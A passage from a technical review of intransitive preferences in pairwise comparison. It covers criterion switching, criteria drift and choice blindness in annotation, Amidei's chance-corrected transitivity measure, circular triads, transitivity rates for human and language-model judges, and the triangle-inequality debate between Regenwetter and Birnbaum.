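Suppose a judge compares X, Y and Z on grammar, fluency and clarity, squares each difference in points, and adds up the squares in each one's favor. X is three points ahead of Y on grammar and two points behind on each of the other criteria, so X wins by 9 to 8. Y beats Z by the same margin because it is three points ahead on fluency and two behind on each of the others. Z beats X by 16 to 2 because it is four points ahead on clarity and only one behind on each of the others.

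According to the theorem, a curved function will produce cycles somewhere among all possible items, but not necessarily in a particular set of texts. Tversky noted that the cycles could be very hard to find without knowing the shape of the functions.

### Comparing whole items or one property at a time

A judge who uses a weighted sum can evaluate each text separately and then compare the totals. The additive difference model describes a judge who compares the texts one criterion at a time. Tversky suggested that the display affects which method people use. If they see the items one after the other, they are more likely to form an overall view of each, and comparisons of overall views are transitive. If they see the items one property at a time, they are more likely to judge by the differences on each property. Tversky compared these displays to an election campaign in which each candidate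 appears alone and speaks on every issue, and one in which all the candidates speak on one issue before moving to the next.

Comparing two items attribute by attribute is easier than scoring each one as a whole. For example, comparing two candidates' intelligence is simpler than combining one candidate's intelligence and emotional stability into a single value. Comparing attributes also makes it obvious when one item is slightly better in every respect. And it lets people cancel out differences that seem about equal. Someone choosing between two houses might decide that one's better style offsets the other's better location, and then consider only price and size.

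Tversky argued for the suggestion about display but did not test it. If it is right, the layout of a preference task matters. Showing two texts side by side encourages the judge to look back and forth and notice things like a clumsy phrase or an extra detail, which is closer to comparing differences. That may be part of why people find comparison easier than rating, but it would also allow more cycles.

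### Differences that stand out

A judge with no main criterion can also switch from pair to pair by going by whatever differs most between the two items. According to *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of statistical methods, choices can be systematically intransitive when items have several aspects of interest and different aspects prevail in different comparisons.

A judge of texts X, Y and Z who uses only the largest difference also produces a cycle, choosing X over Y for grammar, Y over Z for fluency and Z over X for clarity. This can't happen with two equally important criteria, because the larger of two opposing differences also determines which text has the higher total. The judge of A, B and C, whose threshold on grammar produces a cycle, would therefore have transitive preferences if they went by the largest difference instead.

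The most suggestive evidence that people change criteria from pair to pair comes from judgments of the shape of electoral districts. Many American state constitutions require legislative districts to be "compact", but few define the word. In *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness*, Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2021) first asked people which of two districts was more compact. The answers were unreliable, both between people and when the same person answered again. The researchers then had people rank 100 districts by compactness, and rank them again two weeks later. For 20 pairs also used in the earlier comparisons, a person's two rankings agreed on the order 88% of the time on average, which was much more consistent than the direct comparisons.

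Kaufman and colleagues suspected that comparing the compactness of districts in separate pairs encourages people to use a different dimension each time. They might judge one pair by roundness and the next by length relative to width. A person who ranks all the districts together has more reason to use one notion of compactness throughout. The researchers also thought that comparing pairs is tedious, that ranking is more engaging, and that people are good at seeing overall patterns. The experiment did not separate these four explanations, so it doesn't show that changing dimensions caused the unreliable answers.

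Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, turned the suspicion into a statistical model and fitted it to the same data. In their model, people share one fixed set of weights for a district's features, but in any comparison they apply the weights only to the few features on which the two districts differ most. A single underlying ranking can then produce intransitive comparisons. In six of seven test sets, the model, trained on 5,150 comparisons, predicted people's full rankings better than a version that always used every feature.

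Bower and Balzano found 48 triples of districts with enough data to check, and none formed a majority cycle (a violation of weak stochastic transitivity). Seventeen violated strong stochastic transitivity, a stricter condition under which A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. In one triple, everyone judged the first district more compact than the second, and 67% judged the second more compact than the third, but only 70% judged the first more compact than the third. If people were switching features, it changed the size of the majorities but didn't reverse any. The percentages pool many people's answers, so we can't tell from them whether any one person's answers formed a cycle.

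Bower and Balzano also tested their model on judgments of shoes, where it did about as well as the version that used every feature. Each question in the shoe study named an attribute, such as comfort or pointiness. We would expect this result if naming the criterion gives people less freedom to switch criteria, but the two datasets are so different that comparing them provides only weak evidence.

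### Criteria that change as the work goes on

A judge's criterion can also change over the course of a task. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this "criteria drift". In a test of a tool for checking the outputs of language models, nine people who used such models at work gave good or bad grades to outputs in which a model had picked out the names mentioned in tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but often discovered what their criteria were by grading.

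The drift took two forms. Some people added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, and others reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Several people went back to change earlier grades. One participant instead twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades, which would make the person's opinion look steadier than it was.

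Later studies have found much the same thing. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria twice, first from the prompt alone and then after reading a model's answers. At the second stage, experts added criteria in response to errors, and ordinary users added them in response to gaps. The criteria also became more alike, because everyone was writing about features of the answers in front of them. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, by Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), 12 people who refined automatic scores for essays, job applications and other texts also discovered their criteria gradually. One of them asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?"

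Practice does not necessarily stop judges from changing criteria. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds. They gradually became familiar with the criteria, but their accuracy did not clearly improve, and they kept confusing one criterion with another. One evaluator seemed to give more credit for length and apparent effort than for factual accuracy.

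All of these people scored or graded single outputs, so none of the studies recorded cycles. In a task with relative judgments, the effect of drift would depend on the order of the pairs. Suppose a judge uses grammar for the first half of a session and fluency for the second. If the pairs come in random order, each is equally likely to fall in either half, and cycles will be about as common as if the judge had tossed a coin for each answer. If the three pairs of each triple come one after another, and no two triples share a pair, the change can affect at most one triple, so the answers will look almost perfectly transitive. Repeating some early pairs at the end would still expose the change.

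Judgments can also shift without a change in criteria. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea in each researcher's set appeared in both rounds. Agreement between the two ratings of its overall quality was 0.59, where 1 is perfect. A single person's score had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before ordinary variation could be ruled out. The weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities did not change detectably, but their scores for the repeated idea on those qualities changed, especially on clarity, where agreement was only 0.28.

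This is a good reason not to blame every change of answer on a change of criterion, but it doesn't show that each researcher's criteria stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues estimated the weights for the group as a whole, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Each researcher also had to score every idea on all eight qualities, which may have kept those qualities in mind more than a question about overall quality alone would have.

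### Choice blindness

Judges' explanations of their choices may not reveal when they switch criteria. People can fail to notice that someone has replaced their choice with another, a phenomenon called choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, and most then explained why they had picked it.

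Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with preference annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the comparisons, they saw the answer they had chosen on a new page and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

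The justifications are more mixed than the 91% figure suggests. In 42 cases, people gave reasons that fitted only the swapped answer, so they had invented a basis for a choice they never made. In 69 cases, the reasons fitted the answer they had chosen, which suggests they remembered something of it. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". Some people may also have noticed the swap without saying so, because nine participants who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

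The swaps were hard to catch because the page showed one answer without its label and participants could not look back at the pair. Many annotation platforms, by contrast, keep both answers in view. Language models first coded the justifications, and people then checked the coding. The participants may have had weak preferences to begin with, since they agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time.

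Wu's experiment bears on what people can report about changing criterion between pairs, though it did not test whether they do so. If annotators can give a sensible reason for a choice they did not make, such reasons are poor evidence of the criterion they actually used. A judge who decided one pair by grammar and the next by fluency could sincerely explain both choices in terms of "clarity".

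## Measuring consistency from triples of comparisons

Because judges seldom notice their own cycles, an evaluator has to measure their consistency from the answers. Amidei does this by adapting the kappa coefficient, a formula that researchers already use for agreement between annotators:

K = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of a judge's triples that are transitive, and P(E) is the share that would be transitive if the judge guessed. K is 1 if every triple is transitive and 0 if the judge does no better than a guesser.

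### What guessing produces

With strict preferences, two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so P(E) is 6/8, or 0.75. If the judge may also declare a tie, each pair has three possible answers, so there are 27 sets.

| Ties in the triple | Possible sets of answers | Transitive sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 |
| One | 12 | 6 |
| Two | 6 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 13 |

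A triple with one tie is transitive if the third item beats both of the tied items or loses to both. A triple with exactly two ties is never transitive, because if A ties with B and B ties with C, transitivity requires A to tie with C. P(E) is therefore 13/27, or about 0.48.

Amidei illustrates the formula with three imaginary annotators who each judge three triples with ties allowed. The last column shows the scores they would get if the same results came from strict preferences.

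| Annotator | Transitive triples | K with ties allowed | K with strict preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | 2 of 3 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| A3 | 1 of 3 | −0.29 | −1.67 |

The paper gives 0.34 and −0.28 for A2 and A3 because of rounding. Its stated range for K, 1 to −1, holds only when ties are allowed. With strict preferences, a judge whose triples were all cycles would score −3.

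A high chance value mainly means that the evaluator needs more triples, so Amidei seems too pessimistic in concluding from it that the measure is unsuitable for strict preferences. With three triples that share no pairs, a guesser gets a perfect score 42% of the time if preferences are strict and 11% if ties are allowed. With 30 such triples and strict preferences, a guesser would get a perfect score less than once in 5,000 attempts.

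### Judges who tie more or less often

The figure of 13/27 assumes that a guesser answers "better", "worse" and "tie" equally often. Real judges don't. Suppose that a guesser declares a tie with probability *t* and gives each of the two strict answers with probability *w*, so that *t* + 2*w* = 1. The single set with three ties has probability *t*³, each of the six transitive sets with one tie has probability *tw*², and each of the six strict rankings has probability *w*³. The chance of a transitive triple is therefore

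*t*³ + 6*tw*² + 6*w*³

This gives 13/27 when *t* is 1/3 and 0.75 when *t* is 0. The last column of the next table shows the score a guesser would get if the evaluator used 13/27 for every *t*.

| Share of ties | Chance of a transitive triple | K of a guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 33% | 0.48 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.41 | −0.15 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.50 |

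A guesser who declares a tie one time in ten gets 0.36, the same score as annotator A2. This matters in practice because annotators' shares of ties ranged from zero to about a quarter in the study of aesthetic judgment mentioned earlier. Guessers at those two extremes would score 0.52 and 0.12, so the one who never declared a tie would look much more consistent. Using each judge's own share of ties in the formula fixes this, except for a judge who declares every pair a tie. All of that judge's triples are transitive, but so are those of a guesser who does the same, so K is undefined (zero divided by zero).

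The evaluator also has to randomise which text appears on which side. Otherwise a judge who always picks the text on the left could get a perfect score. If A always appears to the left of B and C, and B to the left of C, this judge's answers will be A ≻ B, B ≻ C and A ≻ C.

### The score of a judge who switches criteria

A judge who picks between two unrelated criteria at random for every pair produces a cycle in 1/8 of strict triples. P(A) is then 7/8, and K = (7/8 − 3/4) / (1/4) = 0.5. This judge has no fixed criterion but still scores halfway between guessing and perfect consistency. A judge who uses one criterion but guesses on every pair in half of the triples also scores 0.5, so K alone can't be used to distinguish the two. If the first judge uses the second criterion for only one pair in ten, K rises to 0.82.

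Switching criteria depending on the pair can lower the score much more. In Tversky's experiment with college applicants, 30.7% of triples were intransitive, which corresponds to a K of −0.23. The students scored worse than guessers would, although a simple threshold rule predicted their choices well.

### Circular triads

Researchers counted cycles to assess judges long before Amidei's paper. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, called a cycle of three a circular triad and based a "coefficient of consistence" on the number of these triads. Their method applies when one judge has compared every pair in a set and declared no ties.

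Suppose a judge ranks five texts in the order A, B, C, D, E, but prefers E to A when the two appear together.

| Text | Texts it beats | Wins | Pairs among the texts it beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 3 | 3 |
| B | C, D, E | 3 | 3 |
| C | D, E | 2 | 1 |
| D | E | 1 | 0 |
| E | A | 1 | 0 |

Every transitive triple has exactly one text that beats the other two, and a cycle has none. Adding up the last column therefore counts the transitive triples, of which there are seven. Five texts make ten triples, so the other three are cycles. In general, if there are *n* items and item *i* wins *s*ᵢ comparisons, the number of cycles is

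*d* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ − 1)/2

The largest possible number of cycles is (*n*³ − *n*)/24 if *n* is odd and (*n*³ − 4*n*)/24 if it is even. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the actual number of cycles to the largest possible number. For five texts the maximum is five, so this judge scores 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

One contrary answer out of ten caused all three cycles, because A and E are at opposite ends of the ranking. Reversing the answer for B and C would have produced a different ranking with no cycles. In general, reversing the answer for two texts *k* places apart produces *k* − 1 cycles, so the count depends heavily on which answer is reversed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by counting the fewest answers that would have to change to make a set of preferences transitive, which is one in this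 example.

The same judge gets a K of −0.2, because zero means different things on the two measures. K is zero for a guesser, while the coefficient is zero for the most cyclic answers possible. If *r* is the share of triples that are cycles, K for strict preferences is 1 − 4*r*. For five items the coefficient is 1 − 2*r*, and Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, show that the multiplier of *r* rises towards 4 as the number of items grows. The 1940 coefficient and Amidei's K for strict preferences are therefore practically the same with many items, but with few items the coefficient is higher than K. A guesser's coefficient averages 0.5 on five items and close to 0 on a hundred, so coefficients from sets of different sizes shouldn't be compared.

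The formula for *d* and the maximum both fail when judges can declare ties. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, gives the example of four items where A beats B, C beats D, and every other pair ties. All four triples are intransitive, but the maximum without ties is two, so the old coefficient would be −1. To extend the coefficient to ties, Kułakowski worked out which sets of answers are most inconsistent when ties are allowed.

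Triples from the same set of items also overlap. In the example with five texts, each pair belongs to three triples, which is how one answer could spoil three of them. An evaluator therefore can't treat the ten triples as ten independent tests. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) develops confidence intervals for the coefficient that allow for the overlap, but the intervals are only guaranteed to work for large sets. The count of circular triads can also miss real departures from a single ranking. In simulations in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), a test that used circular triads had little power to detect these departures, while a test that combined information from all the comparisons did much better.

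### How often human judges are transitive

The best evidence on single judges comes from research on search engines. In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) asked six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages which of two pages was more relevant to a query. The pages were the top results from three search engines for 51 queries, and the assessors could not declare ties. On average, over 99% of triples were transitive, and the rate was at least 98% for each assessor. A rate of 99% corresponds to a K of 0.96 by Amidei's formula.

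The result may be even stronger than it looks. Carterette and colleagues checked whether an assessor who preferred one page to a second, and the second to a third, also preferred the first to the third. If they counted every such chain, each cycle added three failures, while each transitive triple added one success. Random guessing would then pass 50% of the checks, rather than the 75% expected if each triple counted once.

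These assessors had a broad criterion that covered the topic of the page, how easy it was to find the relevant content, trust in the site, and how well the page matched the likely intent of the query. If they had switched at random between two unrelated criteria, a cycle rate of 1% would mean that one criterion decided only about 2% of the pairs. They could have switched far more often between related criteria without producing more cycles.

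The procedure probably helped too. The page that an assessor preferred stayed on the screen and the next page appeared beside it, so assessors made long runs of connected comparisons, and each comparison typically took about three seconds. This makes it easier to keep one standard in mind than seeing pairs in random order over several hours. Assessors could also mark a page as "Bad", which removed it from later comparisons.

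Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, repeated the exercise with workers from an online platform. For each of 12 queries they took 12 documents and collected answers for all 66 pairs, once with ties allowed and once without. At least three workers judged each pair, and a weighted majority vote decided the answer. Without ties, 96% of triples were transitive, compared with only 75% when ties were allowed.

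The next table shows the answers collected when ties were allowed, grouped by the number of ties in the triple. The last column applies the chance formula to the workers' actual share of ties, 39%.

| Ties in the triple | Average number of triples per query | Transitive | Transitive by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 98% | 75% |
| One | 108 | 90% | 50% |
| Two or three | 65 | 32% | 18% |
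| All triples | 220 | 75% | 45% |

Amidei suggests that the higher chance value for strict preferences could explain why Hui and Berberich found strict preferences transitive and weak ones not. This explains only part of the gap, because after correction for chance, K is still 0.84 for strict preferences and 0.55 with ties allowed.

### Why chains of ties fail

Most of the remaining gap comes from triples with exactly two ties, which are intransitive by definition. The 32% figure is therefore just the share of triples with two or more ties in which all three answers were ties.

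A judge can give such answers without changing criterion. Suppose three documents have relevance scores of 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2, and the judge declares a tie whenever the difference is less than 1. The first document ties with the second, and the second with the third, but the third beats the first. This judge can never prefer A to B and B to C and then call A and C a tie, because the difference between A and C is larger than either of the others. An intransitive triple with two ties may therefore reflect only limited precision, while one with fewer ties must have some other explanation.

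In the crowd data, about 44 of the 55 intransitive triples per query had exactly two ties. If we accept those triples as consistent, 95% of all triples pass, almost the same as the 96% for strict preferences. The chance value also rises to 73%, and K becomes 0.82. Evaluators who allow ties may therefore want to report triples with two ties separately, because counting them as failures, as Amidei's K does, penalises judges for admitting that they can't see a difference.

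The workers also had different ideas of how small a difference has to be to count as a tie. Hui and Berberich measured agreement between workers with another version of kappa and found 0.25 for the three possible answers, but only 0.07 for whether a pair was a tie. A strict worker and a lenient one can each be perfectly consistent and still produce an intransitive triple when their judgments are combined.

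None of these crowd figures measures intra-annotator consistency, because different people usually judged the three pairs of a triple. Pooling their judgments can raise or lower the rate. Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every worker's preferences are transitive, but voting also cancels out individual mistakes. The 96% figure is therefore not comparable with the 99% for the six search assessors.

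The choice of documents also matters, because a high rate of transitivity is easy to achieve if most of the items are clearly different. The 12 documents for each query included four that experts had graded as non-relevant, four as relevant and four as highly relevant. Workers who always preferred the document with the higher grade, but chose at random between documents with the same grade, could produce cycles only in the 12 triples, out of 220, whose documents all had the same grade. On average, a quarter of those 12 would be cycles, so the workers would be transitive in 217 of the 220 triples, or 98.6%, despite guessing on 18 of the 66 pairs.

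### Language-model judges

Studies of language models as judges also find few strict cycles, though they count different things. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare summaries on one named criterion at a time, without ties, and found cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples. A third to two thirds of the articles still had at least one cycle, because each article had eight summaries and therefore 56 triples. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, showed six mostly small models each pair in both orders and treated a changed answer as a tie. They found no strict cycles, but 3.6% to 29.3% of triples were intransitive because they combined two ties with one preference. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, counted violations in larger sets of answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7% of sets of four and 24.3% of sets of five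 contained at least one violation, most of them due to ties. These percentages are higher partly because a set of five contains ten triples. A model with few cycles does not necessarily give repeatable rankings. Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models on decisions about housing and emergency care, and Llama had the fewest cycles but never produced the most repeatable rankings.

### Skipping pairs whose answer seems to follow

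If judges are transitive, they don't need to compare every pair. Amidei describes software that would skip any pair whose order follows from earlier answers. If a judge preferred s1 to s2 and s2 to s3, the program would record s1 as better than s3 without asking the judge. Fifteen web pages make 105 pairs, but Carterette and colleagues estimated that about 40 judgments would be enough if they assumed transitivity and that every other page beats a "Bad" one.

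Skipping pairs also removes the evidence that a judge has switched criteria. The judge of the three train sentences prefers s1 to s2 and s2 to s3 for grammar, but s3 to s1 for fluency. The program will present only two of these pairs, and the ranking depends on which two it presents.

| Answers the judge gives | Answer the program infers | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| s1 ≻ s2, s2 ≻ s3 | s1 ≻ s3 | s1, s2, s3 |
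| s2 ≻ s3, s3 ≻ s1 | s2 ≻ s1 | s2, s3, s1 |
| s3 ≻ s1, s1 ≻ s2 | s3 ≻ s2 | s3, s1, s2 |

All three rankings are transitive, so K would be 1 for each. The first matches the order by grammaticality and the second the order by fluency. The third puts s3 at the top, although it is the least grammatical of the three sentences and only the second most fluent. If the judge had compared all three pairs, the evaluator would at least have seen a cycle.

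Inferring a third tie from two others is unsafe. If a program asked crowd workers about two pairs of a triple chosen at random, got two ties, and recorded the third pair as a tie too, it would be wrong about 40% of the time, based on Hui and Berberich's figures.

Amidei recommends checking the judges on a sample first and assuming transitivity only for those who pass. The sample has to be fairly large to catch judges who switch criteria. A judge who chooses at random between two unrelated criteria for each pair has a 26% chance of getting through ten separate strict triples without a cycle. A judge who uses the second criterion for one pair in ten has a 63% chance.

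An evaluator can save as many comparisons by leaving out pairs at random. As Pokharel and colleagues point out, the share of cycles among the complete triples, those whose three pairs were all judged, is then an unbiased estimate of the share among all triples. Judging 40% of the pairs for 15 web pages would take 42 judgments, about as many as Carterette and colleagues needed, and would leave around 29 complete triples to check. The ranking would be less certain, though, because many pairs would have neither a direct answer nor an inferred one.

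## What a cycle does and does not show about the judge

Counting triples shows how often a judge's answers form a cycle, but very different judges can produce the same one. Take the three sentences from the example of the threshold rule. A, B and C scored 2, 3 and 4 for grammar and 6, 4 and 2 for fluency, so the two criteria rank them in opposite orders. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, there are at least four possible explanations:

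- The judge always goes by fluency and clicked on the wrong sentence when comparing A with C. This is a slip.
- The judge picks a criterion at random for each pair, and happened to use fluency for the first two pairs and grammar for the third.
- The judge goes by fluency when two sentences are close in grammar and by grammar when they are far apart, which is pair-driven switching.
- The judge considers both criteria every time but gives large differences in grammar extra weight, as in the example with squared differences. This is a stable preference that is itself cyclic.

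Psychologists have argued for decades over how to tell these apart, mostly using Tversky's gambles.

### The adviser who picks the nearest room

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) tell a story about Jim, a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. Her majority choices form a cycle, and Jim starts to doubt that she is rational.

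Her explanation is that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and she teaches in three different buildings.

| Day | Nearest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

On any given day, her preferences are transitive. The cycle appears only when Jim combines her choices from different days, for the same reason that comparing the three universities by a majority of criteria produced a cycle.

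The adviser violates weak stochastic transitivity, the condition on majority choices that Tversky used, so a violation doesn't show that someone ever had a cyclic preference. A judge of texts who switches at random among three or more criteria could violate it in the same way. With only two criteria, the judge's majority choices would follow whichever criterion the judge used more often, so they would be transitive unless the judge used both exactly equally often.

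### The triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues propose a different test, based on what they call a mixture model. The model assumes that a person has a transitive ordering every time they choose, but that the ordering can vary from one choice to the next. The probability of choosing x over y, written P(xy), is then the total probability of all the orderings that put x above y. These probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality for any three items:

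P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1

To see why, suppose each ordering earns one point if x is above y and another if y is above z, and loses one if x is above z. Its total can't be more than 1, because an ordering that earns both points also puts x above z and so loses one. The left side of the inequality is the average of this total over all the person's orderings, so it can't be more than 1 either.

For Jim's adviser, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just within the limit. The adviser of another student, Bob, chooses the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. These majority choices are transitive, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so no mixture of orderings can produce the percentages.

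Random switching between transitive criteria is a mixture of this kind, because the criterion doesn't depend on the pair. If a judge uses fluency 70% of the time and grammar otherwise, P(AB), P(BC) and P(AC) are each 0.7, so the sum is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.7. The threshold rule can violate the inequality because the criterion depends on the pair. Fluency always decides A against B and B against C, while grammar always decides A against C, so the sum is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, the same as for the judge with the stable cyclic preference.

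A sum above 1 is therefore evidence against random switching, but a sum of 1 or less doesn't rule out the threshold rule. Suppose a judge follows that rule half the time and goes by grammar alone the other half. Then P(AB) and P(BC) are both 0.5 and P(AC) is 0, so the sum is 1. Guessing also keeps the sum from exceeding 1, since it gives 0.5.

### Tversky's students again

The student described earlier, who chose gamble a over e only three times in 20, also chose a over c 14 times and c over e 12 times. The sum for these three gambles is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15.

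This doesn't show that the student violated the triangle inequality, because the inequality applies to the underlying probabilities and these proportions come from only 20 choices each. If the true probabilities were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.20, the student would be exactly at the limit, and independent choices would still produce a sum of 1.15 or more by chance about one time in four.

Five gambles give 20 triangle inequalities, and this student's choices violate six of them. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all 20 together with a method designed for sets of inequalities, for which the usual significance tests are invalid. The p-value was .34, meaning that a student whose underlying choice probabilities only just satisfied the inequalities would often produce violations this large by chance. Six of Tversky's eight students violated at least one inequality, but only one did so significantly (p =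 .01), and another was borderline (p = .05). The researchers suggest that even the significant result could be a false alarm, because Tversky had picked these eight for seeming prone to cycles. That is possible, but eight tests would produce a p-value of .01 or less by chance only about 8% of the time.

They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student judged every pair in three sets of gambles 20 times: Tversky's set with updated prizes, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Two of the 54 tests were significant, both from the same student, and chance alone would produce two or three.

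### Why the number of cycles says little

The same experiment shows that the number of cycles is a poor way to distinguish the explanations. Each student's answers to one set of gambles contained 200 triples. One student produced 49 cycles, almost exactly as many as guessing would produce, but satisfied every triangle inequality. The student with the significant violations produced only 29 cycles in one of the two sets.

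The count also depends on which answer conflicts with the rest, as in the earlier example with five texts. Regenwetter and colleagues give a more extreme case with shapes numbered from 0 to 101. Someone prefers octagons with larger numbers, except that they prefer octagon 0 to octagon 2, which creates one cycle: 2 over 1, 1 over 0, and 0 over 2. The same person prefers triangles with larger numbers, except that they prefer triangle 0 to triangle 101, which creates 100 cycles, one for every triangle in between. In both cases, reversing a single answer would make the preferences transitive.

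A hundred cycles may therefore come from one slip. In a set this large, with 171,700 triples, they would hardly affect Amidei's K.

### Birnbaum's objections

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum disputed the mixture model in the same journal. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) challenges the assumption that people draw a preference at random from the mixture on every choice. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes two further problems and a different method.

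The first problem is that the mixture model doesn't allow for mistakes. Suppose someone always prefers X to Y to Z, but makes a mistake 10% of the time when comparing X with Y or Y with Z, and 30% of the time when comparing X with Z. They will then choose X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time, and X over Z 70% of the time. These are the figures for Bob's adviser, whom Regenwetter and colleagues present as someone who can't have transitive preferences.

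The second problem is that cyclic preferences can pass the test. A person's preferences might form a cycle in one direction a third of the time, form the opposite cycle a third of the time, and follow the order X, Y, Z otherwise. This person prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and X to Z with probability 2/3 each, so the triangle inequality holds comfortably and weak stochastic transitivity also holds, even though the preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

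Birnbaum asks about each pair twice in a short session and assumes that the person's real preferences don't change during it, so any reversal is a slip. If the chance of a slip is *e*, the two answers differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so a slip rate of 10% produces reversals 18% of the time. The evaluator can then use the slip rates to estimate how often the real preferences were cyclic. The key evidence is a cycle that appears twice in one session. With a 10% slip rate, a person with a transitive ordering will produce the cycle that needs only one slip about 8% of the time, but will produce it twice in a row less than 1% of the time.

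In the 2021 experiment, students chose between gambles that paid different amounts for three equally likely colours of marble. In one triple, X paid $15, $15 and $3, Y paid $10 for every colour, and Z paid $27, $5 and $5. X beats Y on two colours, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so anyone who chooses the gamble that pays more on most colours will have cyclic preferences. There were four such triples, and students judged every pair twice in each of 30 sessions. Birnbaum excluded two students whose answers were close to random, leaving 22.

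The most common pattern was transitive for 20 of the 22. Seven had significantly cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and Birnbaum estimated that 14% of all the preference patterns were cyclic. Some individuals were very consistent:

- One student had the cycle predicted by majority rule an estimated 95% of the time.
- Another gave that cycle on 110 of 120 occasions for two of the triples, and the same transitive order on 113 of 120 occasions for the other two.
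- A third gave mixed answers for 21 sessions and then settled on the cycle, producing it all 64 times in the last eight sessions.

Slips or random switching can't plausibly explain 64 identical cycles in a row. However, the third student's choices over the whole experiment satisfy every triangle inequality, because the earlier sessions balance the later ones. The choices of two others among the seven also satisfy every triangle inequality.

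In this artificial setting, students finished all 30 sessions within two hours, which may have encouraged them to settle on a simple rule and stop thinking. In the check questions, five of them chose a plainly worse gamble more than half the time, apparently because they always took the gamble whose prizes varied least. Birnbaum acknowledges that the design may also have created some of the cyclic preferences.

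The significance test for the triangle inequality requires each choice to be independent of the next, and the two sides also disagree about whether this holds. In Birnbaum's experiment, people reversed their answers 13.5% of the time within a session and 18.1% between sessions, which suggests that preferences persist for a while and then shift. Birnbaum found similar patterns in the data of Regenwetter and colleagues. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Reply*, answered that Birnbaum's tests have an unknown false-alarm rate and give results that don't replicate within the same person. In annotation, preferences seem at least as likely to shift slowly as to be drawn anew for each pair, given the studies in which people's criteria drifted as they worked.

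### Weighing differences or switching criteria

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalyzed Tversky's data and four replications of his experiment. They compared the transitive models with two that allow cycles. One is a threshold rule with some randomness in the answers. The other is a simple version of Tversky's additive difference model, which represents someone who weighs both the prize and the chance of winning in every pair. In this version, the preference for the larger prize weakens steadily as the gambles get further apart.

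The choices of the student whose sum was 1.15 show how the explanations differ. The table gives the share of choices in which the student took the gamble with the larger prize, and the shares we would expect under each explanation.

| Distance between gambles | Student's choices | Weighing differences | Threshold rule | Random switching between prize and chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
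| Two steps | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Three steps | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Four steps | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

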